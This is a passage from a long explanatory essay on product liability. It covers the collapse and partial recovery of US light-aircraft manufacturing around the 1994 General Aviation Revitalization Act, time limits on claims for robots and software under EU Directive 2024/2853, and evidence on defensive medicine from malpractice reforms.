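Other causes may well explain the early part of the fall. By 1983, shipments had dropped to 2,691, 90% of the way from the 1978 peak to the 1994 low. *Planes, claims and automobiles* (Works in Progress, 2022) reports that a US Justice Department working group found product liability insurance was easy to get, and getting cheaper, from the late 1970s into the early 1980s. If insurance was still cheap, it can't have pushed up aircraft prices in those years.

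Claims were already mounting, though. One major manufacturer told GAO that it had around 900 open lawsuits in the early 1980s. Works in Progress reports that in 1982 insurers paid out more than 20 times as much for injuries in aircraft accidents as they collected in premiums. Insurers therefore bore much of the cost for a while, but then they raised their prices or left the market. By the second half of the decade, Cessna was covering the first $50 million of its claims each year and Beech the first $100 million.

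Economic conditions worsened for the industry earlier. Fuel prices jumped in 1979, banks' prime lending rate reached 19% in 1981, and a deep recession followed. Most people can put off buying an aircraft. Spending on private boats fell by 66% between 1979 and 1982, and shipments of recreational vehicles fell by 75% between 1978 and 1980, and there is no comparable lawsuit explanation for those declines.

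The next few years are harder to interpret. Boat sales had recovered by 1985, but aircraft shipments fell by another quarter between 1983 and 1985 and by a further quarter in 1986. Rising liability costs would explain why aircraft seem to have missed the recovery. But recreational vehicles did not return to their old level until 2016.

The industry had also built too many aircraft. Tarry and Truitt, relying partly on interviews with people in the trade, describe dealers who bought new aircraft to resell as inflation pushed up prices. Flight schools ordered more because they expected veterans to rush to train before the government stopped subsidising lessons. When demand fell, buyers who found new aircraft too expensive could choose from the thousands sold in the 1970s, most of which had decades of flying left.

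Shipments had slumped before. They fell from nearly 16,000 in 1966 to under 8,000 in 1970. They had also fallen from 35,000 in 1946 to fewer than 3,000 in 1952, a decade before courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable.

Some pilots blame tax changes for the slump. AVweb's *Will General Aviation Survive?*, written by a pilot who had bought a series of new aircraft, says the investment tax credit and generous depreciation rules made a new aircraft no more expensive than a good used one. Congress did not repeal the credit until 1986, and shipments had already fallen by 89% at the end of 1985, so the repeal may have prolonged the slump but can't have started it.

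People may also have become less interested in flying themselves. The number of student pilots dropped from 150,000 in 1980 to 96,000 in 1994. Clements (2000), in *The Rise and Fall of General Aviation*, finds that the decline of travel in private aircraft correlates strongly with the growth of airline travel after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Clements also finds signs that the market was heading for saturation before deregulation, and that people who wanted to fly for fun were taking up hang gliding, skydiving and ultralight aircraft.

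But many people still wanted a new aircraft if it was cheap enough. In 1993 Americans bought more than 2,000 kits to assemble at home, over twice the number of factory-built aircraft. Selling a kit makes the buyer the manufacturer and leaves the company with much less to be sued for. Kits also avoid factory wages and most of the cost of safety certification, so their popularity shows how much price mattered but not how much of it was due to lawsuits.

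The six experts GAO consulted rated the price of a new aircraft as the biggest cause of the decline, and they gave liability a large role. Three of the six worked for aviation associations, including one for manufacturers. Tarry and Truitt think liability was not the most important cause but may have made the slump deeper and longer. The order of events fits their view better than Meyer's. Recession, high interest rates and a glut of aircraft can account for most of the fall up to 1983, but liability is a more convincing reason why sales kept falling when the economy recovered. It probably also explains why Cessna left the light-aircraft market altogether, since a manufacturer facing only weak demand might have kept a small line open.

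### Did the lawsuits hold back safer aircraft?

Lower sales hurt manufacturers and pilots, but they affected safety only if the aircraft that were never built would have been safer than the ones people flew instead. GAO's experts said that manufacturers had raised their prices in the 1980s without offering important advances in safety or technology. Fear of lawsuits may explain this, but so may low sales, because a company selling a few hundred aircraft a year has few buyers to share the cost of a new design. No independent study has come to light that separates the two explanations for autopilots, avionics (an aircraft's electronics) or engines, and the direct evidence comes from people in the industry.

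The most detailed account is *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment*, by the engineer Bruce Peterman (1994). It describes an engine line, from an unnamed company, whose outside litigation costs and losses between 1982 and 1992 averaged 51% of what the company spent on engineering for that line, varying from 23% to 116% from year to year. The percentage compares two separate sums, so it does not mean that lawsuits took half the engineering budget. If claims stay at $5 million while engineering spending falls from $10 million to $5 million, the ratio rises from 50% to 100%, whatever caused the cut. Peterman also says that in some cases legal paperwork took up 20% of engineers' time, which is a more direct loss to design.

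Peterman had taken a side in the dispute. In 1987 he and Bleck wrote *The Impact of Product Liability Litigation on the Aviation Community*, which made a manufacturer's case for a single federal liability standard. Some of his examples are persuasive even so, because they show a company facing a claim over a sensible decision. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, recommended a standard position for the landing gear and wing flap controls. One manufacturer moved its controls to match, then faced a claim that the new position had confused a pilot.

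Liability concerns also affected pilots' manuals. Pilots who have not trained to fly on instruments must stay out of cloud, but some enter it by accident, and several manuals explained how to keep control until they got out. Lawyers argued that these instructions might encourage such pilots to fly in bad weather, and at least one manufacturer deleted them, along with its advice on taking off from soft ground. The lawyers' worry had some basis, but a pilot already caught in cloud is better off having read the advice.

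According to Sontag, manufacturers were also deterred from improving their designs because engineers had to be ready to explain why an improvement was not the correction of an earlier mistake. When manufacturers remain liable for aircraft they built long ago, plaintiffs can cite a better fuel system on this year's model to argue that every older aircraft without it was defective. The manufacturers with the most aircraft in service therefore have the most to lose by improving.

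On the other side, Peterman says that lawsuits led companies to analyse more carefully how parts might fail and to pay more attention to protecting people in a crash. Engineers became better at their work after hard questioning by lawyers. But he concludes that little if any of the improvement in light-aircraft safety came from litigation.

Fear of lawsuits also affected what companies kept on file. Peterman reports that some strictly enforced a policy of destroying records that the law did not require them to keep and that had no proven value to the company. Old notes contained engineers' doubts and guesses, which a lawyer could read to a jury years later. Anyone who later wanted to revive a discarded idea had to pay to produce the data again, and that expense could be enough to leave the idea undeveloped.

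Peterman presents this as a defence against unfair readings of honest notes. But missing records can also hide evidence of wrongdoing. After a Piper Cheyenne crashed in Ireland, killing four passengers, a federal court in Florida found that Piper had concealed, altered and destroyed incriminating evidence over six years. In 1984 the court punished Piper by taking away its right to contest liability, and Piper agreed to a $10 million judgment.

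The history of the Beech Bonanza is hard to reconcile with Peterman's view that lawsuits did little for safety. Beech introduced the aircraft in 1947 with an unusual V-shaped tail and sold more than 10,000. Tarry and Truitt, drawing largely on an article in the trial lawyers' magazine *Trial*, report that about 250 broke up in the air, killing more than 500 people. A government engineer recommended redesigning the tail in 1956. Two years later, an internal company report put the extra cost of a conventional tail at $1,047 per aircraft. Federal accident investigators later found that the otherwise identical model with a conventional tail broke up less than a twentieth as often.

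Beech blamed pilots for flying too fast and won every case until the mid-1980s, when an Alabama jury decided that the tail's design had caused the death of pilot Joseph Beyer. The company corrected the fault only after that verdict and another prominent crash, nearly 30 years after the engineer's recommendation. Beyer's aircraft was 23 years old when it crashed, so the 1994 law would ordinarily have barred the suit.

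Accident statistics do not show whether lawsuits helped or hurt overall. Robert Martin, whose work Tarry and Truitt discuss, found that fatal accident rates improved faster between 1950 and 1969 than in the next 20 years, when strict liability applied. Tarry and Truitt reply that improvements come more easily while a technology is young. According to GAO, the accident rate fell from about 10 to about 7 per 100,000 flight hours between 1982 and 1998, but that period includes both the height of the lawsuits and the years after Congress limited them.

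Nelson and Drews come closest to addressing whether liability kept people in more dangerous aircraft. They argue that high liability costs left pilots flying older aircraft, and estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices for factory-built aircraft also led some buyers to choose homebuilt ones, which have more accidents. If Nelson and Drews are right, lawsuits meant to make aircraft safer made flying more dangerous by adding a cost to new aircraft that buyers of old ones did not pay.

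The estimate is hard to reconcile with GAO's report that pilot error causes more than two-thirds of accidents. If ageing had raised the number of accidents from 100 to 130, pilot error would account for at least 87 of them, leaving at most 43, of which ageing would have to explain 30. AOPA reports that accidents from mechanical or maintenance failure fell after 1983, even as the fleet grew older, though it was arguing at the time against rules that might force owners to retire their aircraft.

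An ageing fleet could still do harm if older aircraft make pilots' mistakes more likely or more deadly. New light aircraft had shoulder belts by the late 1970s, according to Air Facts Journal's *Carnage in the beginning…*. A belt can save someone's life without preventing the crash, so the accident rate would not show the harm of flying without one.

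## What happened after suits over old aircraft were cut off?

The Senate passed the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* by 91 votes to 8, and President Clinton signed it that August. The Act, a federal statute of repose for small aircraft, bars suits against a manufacturer over any accident more than 18 years after the aircraft's first delivery to a buyer or dealer. If a pilot died in an aircraft delivered in January 1980, the family could sue over a crash in December 1997 but not over one in February 1998.

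The Act covers any aircraft that the FAA certified for fewer than 20 passengers, unless it was flying a scheduled passenger service at the time of the accident. This includes helicopters and business jets as well as two-seat trainers. The Act overrides state laws that would allow suits after its time limit, but leaves shorter state limits in place.

Each new part has its own 18-year limit, which starts when the part is installed. If a mechanic fitted a new fuel pump in 1995 to an aircraft built in 1970, the pump's maker would remain liable until 2013 for accidents the pump caused, while the aircraft's maker would owe nothing for the original design.

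### Who can still sue

Some claims can still be brought after 18 years. A manufacturer must honour a written warranty that runs longer. Passengers travelling for emergency medical treatment can still sue, and so can people who were not aboard, such as someone in a house that the aircraft hits. Rodriguez explains that Congress added the exceptions for patients and bystanders because pilots were giving up their rights willingly and patients and bystanders were not. AOPA had told Congress that 92% of pilots supported the Act. The Act treats a pilot's child who is a passenger the same way as the pilot, although the child made no such choice.

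A claimant can also get past the limit by showing that the manufacturer knowingly misrepresented required information to the FAA, or concealed or withheld it. The information must bear on the aircraft's performance, maintenance or operation and be causally linked to the injury. The claimant has to set out specific facts at the start of the suit and then prove them.

Rodriguez describes a California case over a Bell helicopter built in 1976. Its tail rotor failed in 1998, and the crash killed four people and injured two. In 1989 Bell had won FAA approval to extend the part's maintenance interval from 4,000 hours to 5,000, without telling the agency about at least five military crashes attributed to the same part. An appeals court let the suit go ahead.

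Rodriguez thinks the exception would also have exposed Beech to suits over the V-tailed Bonanza, whose weakness the company denied for decades. That is plausible but uncertain. The FAA may not have required Beech to report a private estimate of what a stronger tail would cost. A family suing Beech would also need to know roughly what the company had withheld before a court ordered it to hand over its files.

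Supporters of the Act argued that a defect should appear within 18 years. By then an aircraft has normally had 18 annual inspections and one to three engine overhauls, nearly all by mechanics who do not work for the manufacturer. The FAA can still order repairs to a model of any age, and it has required owners of early V-tailed Bonanzas to modify the tail. But Beech took nearly 30 years to correct that tail, so 18 years is not always long enough.

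### More aircraft, at higher prices

Manufacturers soon faced fewer suits. In 1997 Cessna's general counsel estimated that new suits were coming in at less than half the average rate of the five years before the 1994 Act. One manufacturer's open suits fell from about 900 in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, though some of that drop may have come before the Act.

Production partly recovered too. Cessna decided in December 1994 to build a new factory for single-engine aircraft, which opened in Kansas in 1996, and Piper came out of bankruptcy in 1995. GAO reports that American manufacturers shipped 2,816 aircraft in 2000, up from 928 in 1994, and that shipments of piston aircraft rose nearly fourfold. Total shipments in 2000 were still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure.

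The average price of a new piston aircraft rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, a 25% increase after inflation. Cessna's counsel said its four-seat 172 cost $3,000 less in 1997 than in 1986, after inflation. Both figures may be right, because the average rises when buyers choose larger aircraft. But neither suggests that manufacturers had been adding $70,000 to $100,000 in liability costs to the price of each aircraft and then stopped.

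The Act gave makers little reason to cut prices, because it reduced their liability much more for aircraft already sold than for new ones. Ending claims after 18 years cuts the amount a maker had to set aside for each new aircraft from about $16,000 to about $12,000, a saving of less than 5% on an $85,000 aircraft. In a 2008 draft of *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, the economists Helland and Tabarrok calculate that the Act immediately ended makers' liability for 65% of general aviation aircraft.

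Cutting off suits over old aircraft makes a company richer and easier to finance, but it does not make the next aircraft much cheaper to sell. In principle, it should not have affected Cessna's judgment of whether a new 172 would be profitable. But Cessna had promised Congress that it would reopen its production lines if the Act passed, and keeping that promise may explain part of the revival.

GAO's six experts rated the Act as the biggest reason for the recovery in manufacturing. They also named the strong economy and the spread of fractional ownership, in which several people or companies buy shares in one aircraft. Fractional ownership mainly helped sales of business aircraft, so it does little to explain the revival of small piston models. Flying recovered more slowly than manufacturing. Hours flown rose by 32% between 1994 and 1999, but the number of student, private and commercial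 pilots fell by 10% between 1994 and 1998 before it began to rise. The experts blamed the price of aircraft and a lasting loss of interest in flying. *Why Don't We Have Flying Cars?* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, a blog to which Tabarrok contributes, lists growing FAA regulation as well as liability as a cause of the industry's decline. The Act did nothing about regulation.

Some of the liability seems to have shifted from manufacturers to other businesses. Rodriguez reports that manufacturers' insurance premiums stabilised after the Act, while premiums for some repair shops and flying schools tripled as lawyers looked for other defendants. Helland and Tabarrok doubt that victims recovered much from these other defendants, because firms that sell or lease aircraft can usually rely on the manufacturer's defences. Their argument does not apply to a mechanic accused of a careless repair.

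The best evidence that the Act helped bring new technology to market comes from Unison Industries, which made magnetos, the traditional ignition system for piston engines. Before 1985 Unison was developing an electronic ignition that would have improved engine performance and needed less maintenance. It shelved the project, fearing that a better system would cast doubt on the magnetos already in use. After the Act passed, Unison spent $3 million on development and $400,000 on equipment to bring the product to market. An executive told a Senate hearing in 1997 that the company would not have made the investment without the Act. The executive was defending a law that benefited the company, but the account fits the timing and the earlier complaints from aircraft engineers. The gain to safety was indirect, since electronic ignition mostly made engines cheaper and better.

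### What owners did once they could not sue

When a law changes a manufacturer's liability, the manufacturer and its customers usually both adjust, and accident figures reflect both responses. The 18-year rule makes it possible to separate them. When an aircraft turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer, but the aircraft itself does not change. The manufacturer settled its design long ago, and every aircraft of the same model shares that design.

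*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this cutoff to measure moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of an accident. Suppose a $300 precaution lowers the chance of a $100,000 accident by half a percentage point, which saves $500 on average. An owner who expects to recover 60% of any loss from the manufacturer saves only $200, so they skip the precaution. Once the aircraft turns 18, the owner can no longer count on that money, so they save the full $500 and take the precaution.

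However a loss from a new aircraft is divided between manufacturer and owner, at least one of them lacks a full reason to be careful. This problem doesn't arise with an old aircraft, because its manufacturer has no design decisions left to make.

In their 2008 draft, Helland and Tabarrok matched the FAA's register of more than 210,000 aircraft to accident records from 1982 to 2003. They sampled 20,000 aircraft, half of which had been in an accident, and weighted the results because the true share was 13%. They then compared aircraft over and under 18 years old, before and after the Act, adjusting for model, year built, age, uses and general trends.

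The published paper estimates that the probability of an accident fell by 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*. The draft's main estimate was 11.2%, which would take the rate from about 7.4 accidents a year per 1,000 aircraft to 6.6. Helland and Tabarrok then looked only at the years after 1994, when aircraft reached the cutoff age one by one, and found a fall of 11.6%. When they assumed instead that Congress had passed the Act in 1987, they found no fall. A comparison of 17-year-old aircraft with 19-year-old ones showed a drop of about 16%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

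These figures count accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown, so they improve when owners stop flying some of their aircraft. In the draft, the share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5% when owners lost the right to sue. If the retired aircraft would have crashed as often as the rest, retirement alone could account for more than a third of the fall in accidents per aircraft. The share of hours flown at night, when accidents are more often fatal, dropped by about two-thirds from a low base of 13%. The night-flying estimate comes from a survey that ended in 1996, only two years after the Act.

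The use of seat belts and flight plans was harder to study, because official records showed it only for aircraft that had crashed. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on weather, since these should happen to careful and careless pilots more evenly. The table gives the draft's results for those accidents.

| Precaution | Average over the whole period | Estimated change after losing the right to sue |
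|---|---|---|
| Crew wearing seat belts | 90% | up 5 points |
| Aircraft inspected in the past year | 66% | up 14 points |
| Flight plan filed | 32% | up 13 points |
| Pilot up to date with flight reviews | 78% | no clear change |
| Emergency beacon working | 33% | no clear change |

These estimates are less reliable than the ones for accidents because they do not adjust for the year. If all pilots were becoming more likely to wear seat belts in the 1990s, some of that trend would appear as an effect of the Act. A combined measure of all the precautions, which does adjust for the year, rose by about 10% in the weather accidents but by only 1% to 2% in accidents generally.

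The draft and the published paper also differ on which accidents declined. In the draft, only minor ones did, and they would have had to disappear almost completely to produce the overall result, which Helland and Tabarrok thought was too large a change. A drop only in minor accidents could also mean that owners reported fewer of them once they had nobody to sue. In the published version, both minor and major accidents declined where no mechanical failure was involved, which is more believable because pilots control those risks. The draft also estimated that the Act prevented about 58 deaths a year, but this assumed that deaths fell in line with all accidents, which the draft's finding of a drop only in minor accidents did not support.

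Repair shops and flying schools may also have inspected old aircraft more often and stopped renting them out at night because they were facing more suits. If so, part of the improvement came from moving liability to people who could still prevent accidents, rather than from ending it.

Tabarrok calls the Act a win for both the industry and safety. But Helland and Tabarrok could not estimate the burden of the precautions, such as the loss to a pilot who gives up night flying. Their study also does not measure how the Act changed manufacturers' care. The first aircraft built under the Act did not turn 18 until 2012, nine years after the data ended. A manufacturer designing an aircraft in 1995 knew that the Act would protect it from some claims far in the future, but a study of aircraft from the 1970s cannot show whether manufacturers responded by taking less care or by introducing safety equipment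 sooner.

### The Cirrus parachute

Cirrus, which began by selling kit aircraft, delivered its first factory-built SR20 in 1999. The SR20 carries a parachute that can lower the whole plane to the ground. The industry had said lawsuits were preventing this kind of safety advance, and the SR20 arrived soon after Congress limited them.

The Act gave Cirrus little direct help. The company had no old factory-built aircraft for the Act to protect from claims, and its first SR20 remained open to claims until 2017. By the earlier calculation, the limit would eliminate about a quarter of a newcomer's expected claims on each aircraft, but only far in the future. Cessna and Piper gained much more, so the Act removed an advantage that Cirrus would have had over them.

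The Act may have helped Cirrus indirectly. Cirrus bought engines and other parts from suppliers with decades of old products in service, and the Act protected those suppliers too. It may also have made investors less wary of the industry. But Cirrus introduced the parachute while it was fully liable for every aircraft it had sold, and reassuring frightened passengers is a good reason to offer one regardless of the law. The timing alone is weak evidence that the Act led to the parachute.

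### Time limits for robots, vehicles and software

A time limit on claims matters most for products that last. If a delivery robot or a car stays in use for 20 years and leads to claims at a steady rate, a ten-year limit cuts the expected cost of those claims at the time of sale by nearly 40%, at 5% interest. The limit barely reduces the cost of claims over an AI model that its developer runs on its own servers and replaces within months, because users will have stopped relying on the model long before the limit takes effect. The exception is harm that emerges slowly, such as an illness caused by a flaw in software that controls the dose of a drug.

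The case for the 1994 Act also depended on who controls the risk after the sale. Pilots choose when to fly and owners choose their mechanics, so ending the manufacturer's liability put the cost of accidents on people who could reduce the risk. A passenger in a driverless car can do little except wear a seat belt, while the manufacturer can update the car's driving software every month. Ending liability for driverless cars is therefore unlikely to reduce accidents the way Helland and Tabarrok found it did in aviation. In their draft, they also warn against generalising, since aviation is heavily regulated and its customers have unusually good safety information.

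State limits on product claims vary widely. In a list from 1997 that Rodriguez reproduces, Oregon barred claims after eight years, Connecticut, Indiana and Tennessee after ten, and Iowa after 15. Kansas and Washington tied the limit to a product's useful safe life, presumed to be ten years in Kansas and 12 in Washington unless the claimant proved otherwise. Arizona's supreme court struck down its state's limit in 1993. Many states had no general limit for products, so whether the maker of a robot sold nationwide still faced claims over an old unit could depend on the state.

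The 1994 Act does not bar suits over the injury or death of people who were not aboard the aircraft, but these other limits may lack that exception. Under a ten-year limit with the exception, the family of a pedestrian killed by an 11-year-old car could still sue.

Copying the aircraft rule for cars could also reward makers for abandoning old vehicles. If each software update counted as a replacement part, a company that updated its cars monthly would always be liable for the software, while its liability for the original brakes and cameras would end on schedule. A company that stopped updating would eventually be free of liability for both.

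The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable, even if they were not at fault, for defective products that injure people or damage their private property or data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The Directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats software developers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

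Under the Directive, claims expire ten years after the product goes on the market, unless the injured person has already sued. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal publication, advises companies with long-lived products to consider the longer period when they arrange insurance and decide how long to keep documents. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. That makes it riskier to destroy old files, as some aircraft makers did.

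An update restarts the ten years only if it is a "substantial modification". Product safety law can define that term for a particular kind of product. Otherwise the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Changes an AI system makes to itself through continuous learning can qualify too.

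If a company sells a warehouse robot in January 2027, the period for suing over it ends in January 2037, and a later security fix doesn't change that. If an update in January 2035 lets the robot lift hospital patients, a use the company had never planned for, the period for the modified robot runs to January 2045. An update that only reduces the risk of accidents would not normally restart the period. New driving software that prevented most crashes but caused a few of an unfamiliar kind might restart it, which would give a manufacturer in the ninth year of a product's life a reason to hold the software back.

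During the ten years, the Directive ties liability to control of the product. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if it still had the power to update the product and the defect was caused by its own software or its failure to supply updates needed for safety. The 1994 Act is based on the assumption that control passes to owners and mechanics, while the Directive allows for the possibility that manufacturers of connected products keep it.

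The Directive also addresses the fear that led Unison to shelve its ignition system. A court may not find a product defective solely because a better one exists or because the manufacturer later improved it. A plaintiff can still use other evidence that the old version was unsafe, so the rule reduces the legal risk of improving a product but doesn't eliminate it. Member states may not cap what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the Directive, so the time limits are the main relief for makers of long-lived machines. By 9 December 2030 the European Commission must report on the Directive's costs and benefits, including whether companies can still buy product liability insurance.

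## Does the fear of being sued make doctors use more technology or less?

Aircraft owners took more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Doctors, by contrast, use technology on patients who can sue them, and fear of a lawsuit may partly determine whether they use a machine or avoid it. American states have changed their malpractice laws many times over the past forty years, so economists have had many chances to measure how doctors respond.

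Defensive medicine can mean doing more or doing less. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of more than 100 findings, calls it positive when doctors provide unnecessary services so that nobody can accuse them of missing something, and negative when they avoid a risky procedure for fear of a suit if it goes wrong. An emergency doctor who orders a brain scan for every headache is practising the positive kind, and a surgeon who turns away a frail patient may be practising the negative kind.

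Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, offer a model that covers both. Let b be what a doctor gains by performing a procedure instead of doing without it, counting the patient's health, the fee and the doctor's own time. Let e_P be the chance of a mistake that could bring a claim if the doctor goes ahead, e_N the chance if the doctor does not, and H the average cost of such a mistake to the doctor. In a simplified version of the model, the doctor goes ahead when

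b > (e_P − e_N)·H

If skipping the procedure carries more legal risk than performing it, the right-hand side is negative, and the doctor performs it even when b is slightly below zero. If performing it carries more legal risk, the doctor skips it even when b is slightly above zero. Reducing H shrinks both distortions, so a law that protects doctors can reduce the use of one treatment and increase the use of another.

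Currie and MacLeod trace the fear of being sued to what malpractice insurance does not cover, such as the strain of a lawsuit, the time it takes and the harm to a doctor's reputation. Any payment made on a doctor's behalf goes into a federal database that hospitals can search. H excludes the damages a jury awards, because insurance nearly always covers those, and premiums depend on a doctor's specialty and area, not on the doctor's own record.

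Suppose a mistake costs a doctor $50,000 in these ways, and the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 without a scan and 1 in 5,000 with it. The scan then saves the doctor $40 on average, so the doctor will order it unless its drawbacks outweigh $40. If a new law halves the $50,000, the saving falls to $20, and the doctor stops ordering only the scans with drawbacks between $20 and $40. Scans that earn the doctor a fee may have no net drawback, in which case the doctor will keep ordering them.

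The same reasoning gives different predictions for different AI tools. Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist to check adds a precaution, so fear of lawsuits should encourage doctors to use it. Software that clears normal scans without a radiologist replaces a doctor's judgment. If it missed a cancer, the hospital would have to explain why no doctor had looked at the scan, so the same fear should discourage its use. Suppose radiologists miss ten cancers in every 10,000 scans and one miss in ten leads to a claim, while the software misses five but three in ten lead to claims. Using the software would halve the missed cancers but raise the expected number of claims from one to 1.5.

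### Patients who cannot sue

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) measured defensive medicine using the records of all elderly patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. Many states changed their liability laws between those years. Medical spending fell by 5% to 9% where the changes directly reduced the liability pressure on doctors, as a damages cap does. Deaths and complications did not change substantially, so the extra spending had probably done patients little good.

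Not every study has found this result. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a 2009 study by Sloan and Shadle that found no effect of liability reform on Medicare payments for heart attacks, breast cancer, stroke or diabetes. State reforms are also an imprecise measure of fear, because patients can still sue after a state caps damages, and nobody knows how much safer doctors feel as a result.

The US military's health system comes closer to removing the risk of being sued. Active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, under a doctrine that dates from a 1950 court ruling. They can now seek compensation through an administrative scheme, but the Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (2023) notes that they still cannot sue. Their families can, as can service members treated at civilian hospitals.

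| Patient | Treated on a base | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this pattern to isolate the effect of immunity. Suppose service members receive 10% less care on a base than off it, while family members receive 5% less. The family members' gap must come from something else about base hospitals, which leaves 5% for immunity. Their paper, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), estimates the actual reduction in inpatient spending at about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Most of the reduction came during diagnosis. Patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

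Patients have some choice of hospital, and sicker service members might prefer civilian ones. Frakes and Gruber therefore studied the closure of 15 base hospitals between 2003 and 2013, some of which became clinics without inpatient beds. Patients living within 40 miles became 23% less likely to receive inpatient care on any base. The intensity of service members' treatment then rose by 3% to 4% compared with that of other patients in the same areas, according to their online appendix.

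That supports the main finding but does not match it exactly. The closures moved only about 13 in every 100 service members off base. If those 13 accounted for the whole rise, each must have received over a fifth more care, so closing a hospital may have changed treatment in other ways too. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive.

The finding of no harm also calls for caution. Fewer than one patient in 200 in the sample died within 90 days of admission, so a small increase in deaths would be hard to detect. Service members are younger and healthier than most hospital patients. Military doctors are also more likely to earn a salary, so they tend to lose less income than other doctors when they skip a test.

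### Childbirth

The result for childbirth was the opposite. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) applied the same method to births and also compared different deliveries by the same mother. The study covered about a million births in military families, and immunity made caesarean sections about 4% more common, according to MIT News's *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"*. Patient outcomes did not measurably worsen.

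Fear of lawsuits could push obstetricians toward caesareans or away from them. An obstetrician who waits too long to operate may face a claim over an injured baby, but a caesarean is surgery and can injure both mother and child. Gruber's explanation is that doctors who worry about "errors of commission", meaning harm caused by treatment, may treat less. Obstetricians usually earn more from a caesarean, so legal risk may offset some of the financial incentive to operate.

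Currie and MacLeod had already found a similar pattern in American birth records from 1989 to 2001. Caps on damages for pain and suffering raised the chance of a caesarean by about 5%, and of induced labour by a similar proportion. Fees for a caesarean were roughly double those for a normal delivery, so when doctors became less afraid of liability, they chose the more profitable procedure more often.

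Reforms to joint and several liability had the reverse effect. Under this rule, a patient injured by several parties can collect the whole award from any one of them. If a doctor and a nurse both make mistakes during a delivery, the patient may collect everything from the nurse's employer, usually a hospital with plenty of money. The reforms that Currie and MacLeod studied let patients collect the whole award only from defendants who were at least half to blame. Caesareans fell by about 7%, and preventable complications, which had risen under caps, fell by 13%. They argue that the reforms tied each doctor's legal risk more closely to the doctor's own care.

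Three pieces of evidence suggest that the effect of tort reform wasn't a coincidence. Most of the laws applied to all injury suits, so legislators were unlikely to have passed them in response to trends in childbirth. In Illinois and Ohio, courts struck down whole packages of reforms two years after they passed, so researchers could study rule changes in both directions. Tort reform also had no effect on complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a baby in the breech position.

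The caps result is less secure than the other one. States often passed several reforms at the same time, and the estimates for caps changed when Currie and MacLeod analysed each reform alone instead of together. Later research has not settled the matter. Among the studies of obstetric procedures in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, ten findings show reforms reducing intensive treatment, ten show them increasing it and 30 show no clear effect.

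### Reforms that left testing alone

If doctors order scans mainly to avoid lawsuits, we should see it in emergency rooms, where doctors know little about their patients and have expensive equipment nearby. Between 2003 and 2005, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina raised the standard for suing over emergency care from ordinary negligence to gross negligence, a much more serious degree of carelessness. Lawyers in those states described the change as "virtual immunity", according to the medical news site MDedge.

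*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared Medicare patients' emergency visits in the three states with those in ten neighbouring states, using nearly 3.9 million visits to 1,166 hospitals between 1997 and 2011. The laws did not reduce advanced imaging or hospital admissions. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia but did not fall in the other two states. In RAND's *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce 'Defensive Medicine'* (2014), Waxman suggests that "the path of least resistance still may favor resource-intensive care".

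However, *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that between 2008 and 2017, emergency departments admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in places with more malpractice claims. These places may also differ in other ways, such as how many hospital beds they have to fill, so this is weaker evidence than evidence from a change in the law.

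Caps on malpractice damages adopted in the 2000s had a more surprising effect. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, a Cato Institute paper by Paik, Black and Hyman, reports that doctors "do more" for Medicare patients after a cap. Spending rose in Part B, which pays for doctors' services. Because Medicare sets its own prices, the rise must reflect more or costlier services. For the same reason, the data cannot show whether cheaper malpractice insurance eventually lowers prices outside Medicare.

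*Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black) used records of individual patients and found that some of the extra spending went to tests. Rates of the main imaging tests rose after caps, as did Medicare spending on laboratory tests and radiology. Heart procedures such as stents and bypass surgery did not rise and probably fell, and there was no sign of a change in deaths. An earlier conference paper, *Medical Malpractice Reform and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Black and Farmer, 2016), points out that caps can raise spending by making doctors more willing to take on high-risk patients. That could account for some of the extra tests, but it doesn't explain why the riskier heart procedures didn't increase too.

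Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on malpractice damages reduce the use of medical services outside diagnosis and childbirth, with no clear loss of quality. They find no clear effect on diagnostic testing, the form of defensive medicine that people complain about most. The Kentucky Hospital Association supported the research, and hospitals have an interest in limits on malpractice suits, but the finding on testing does not help their case.

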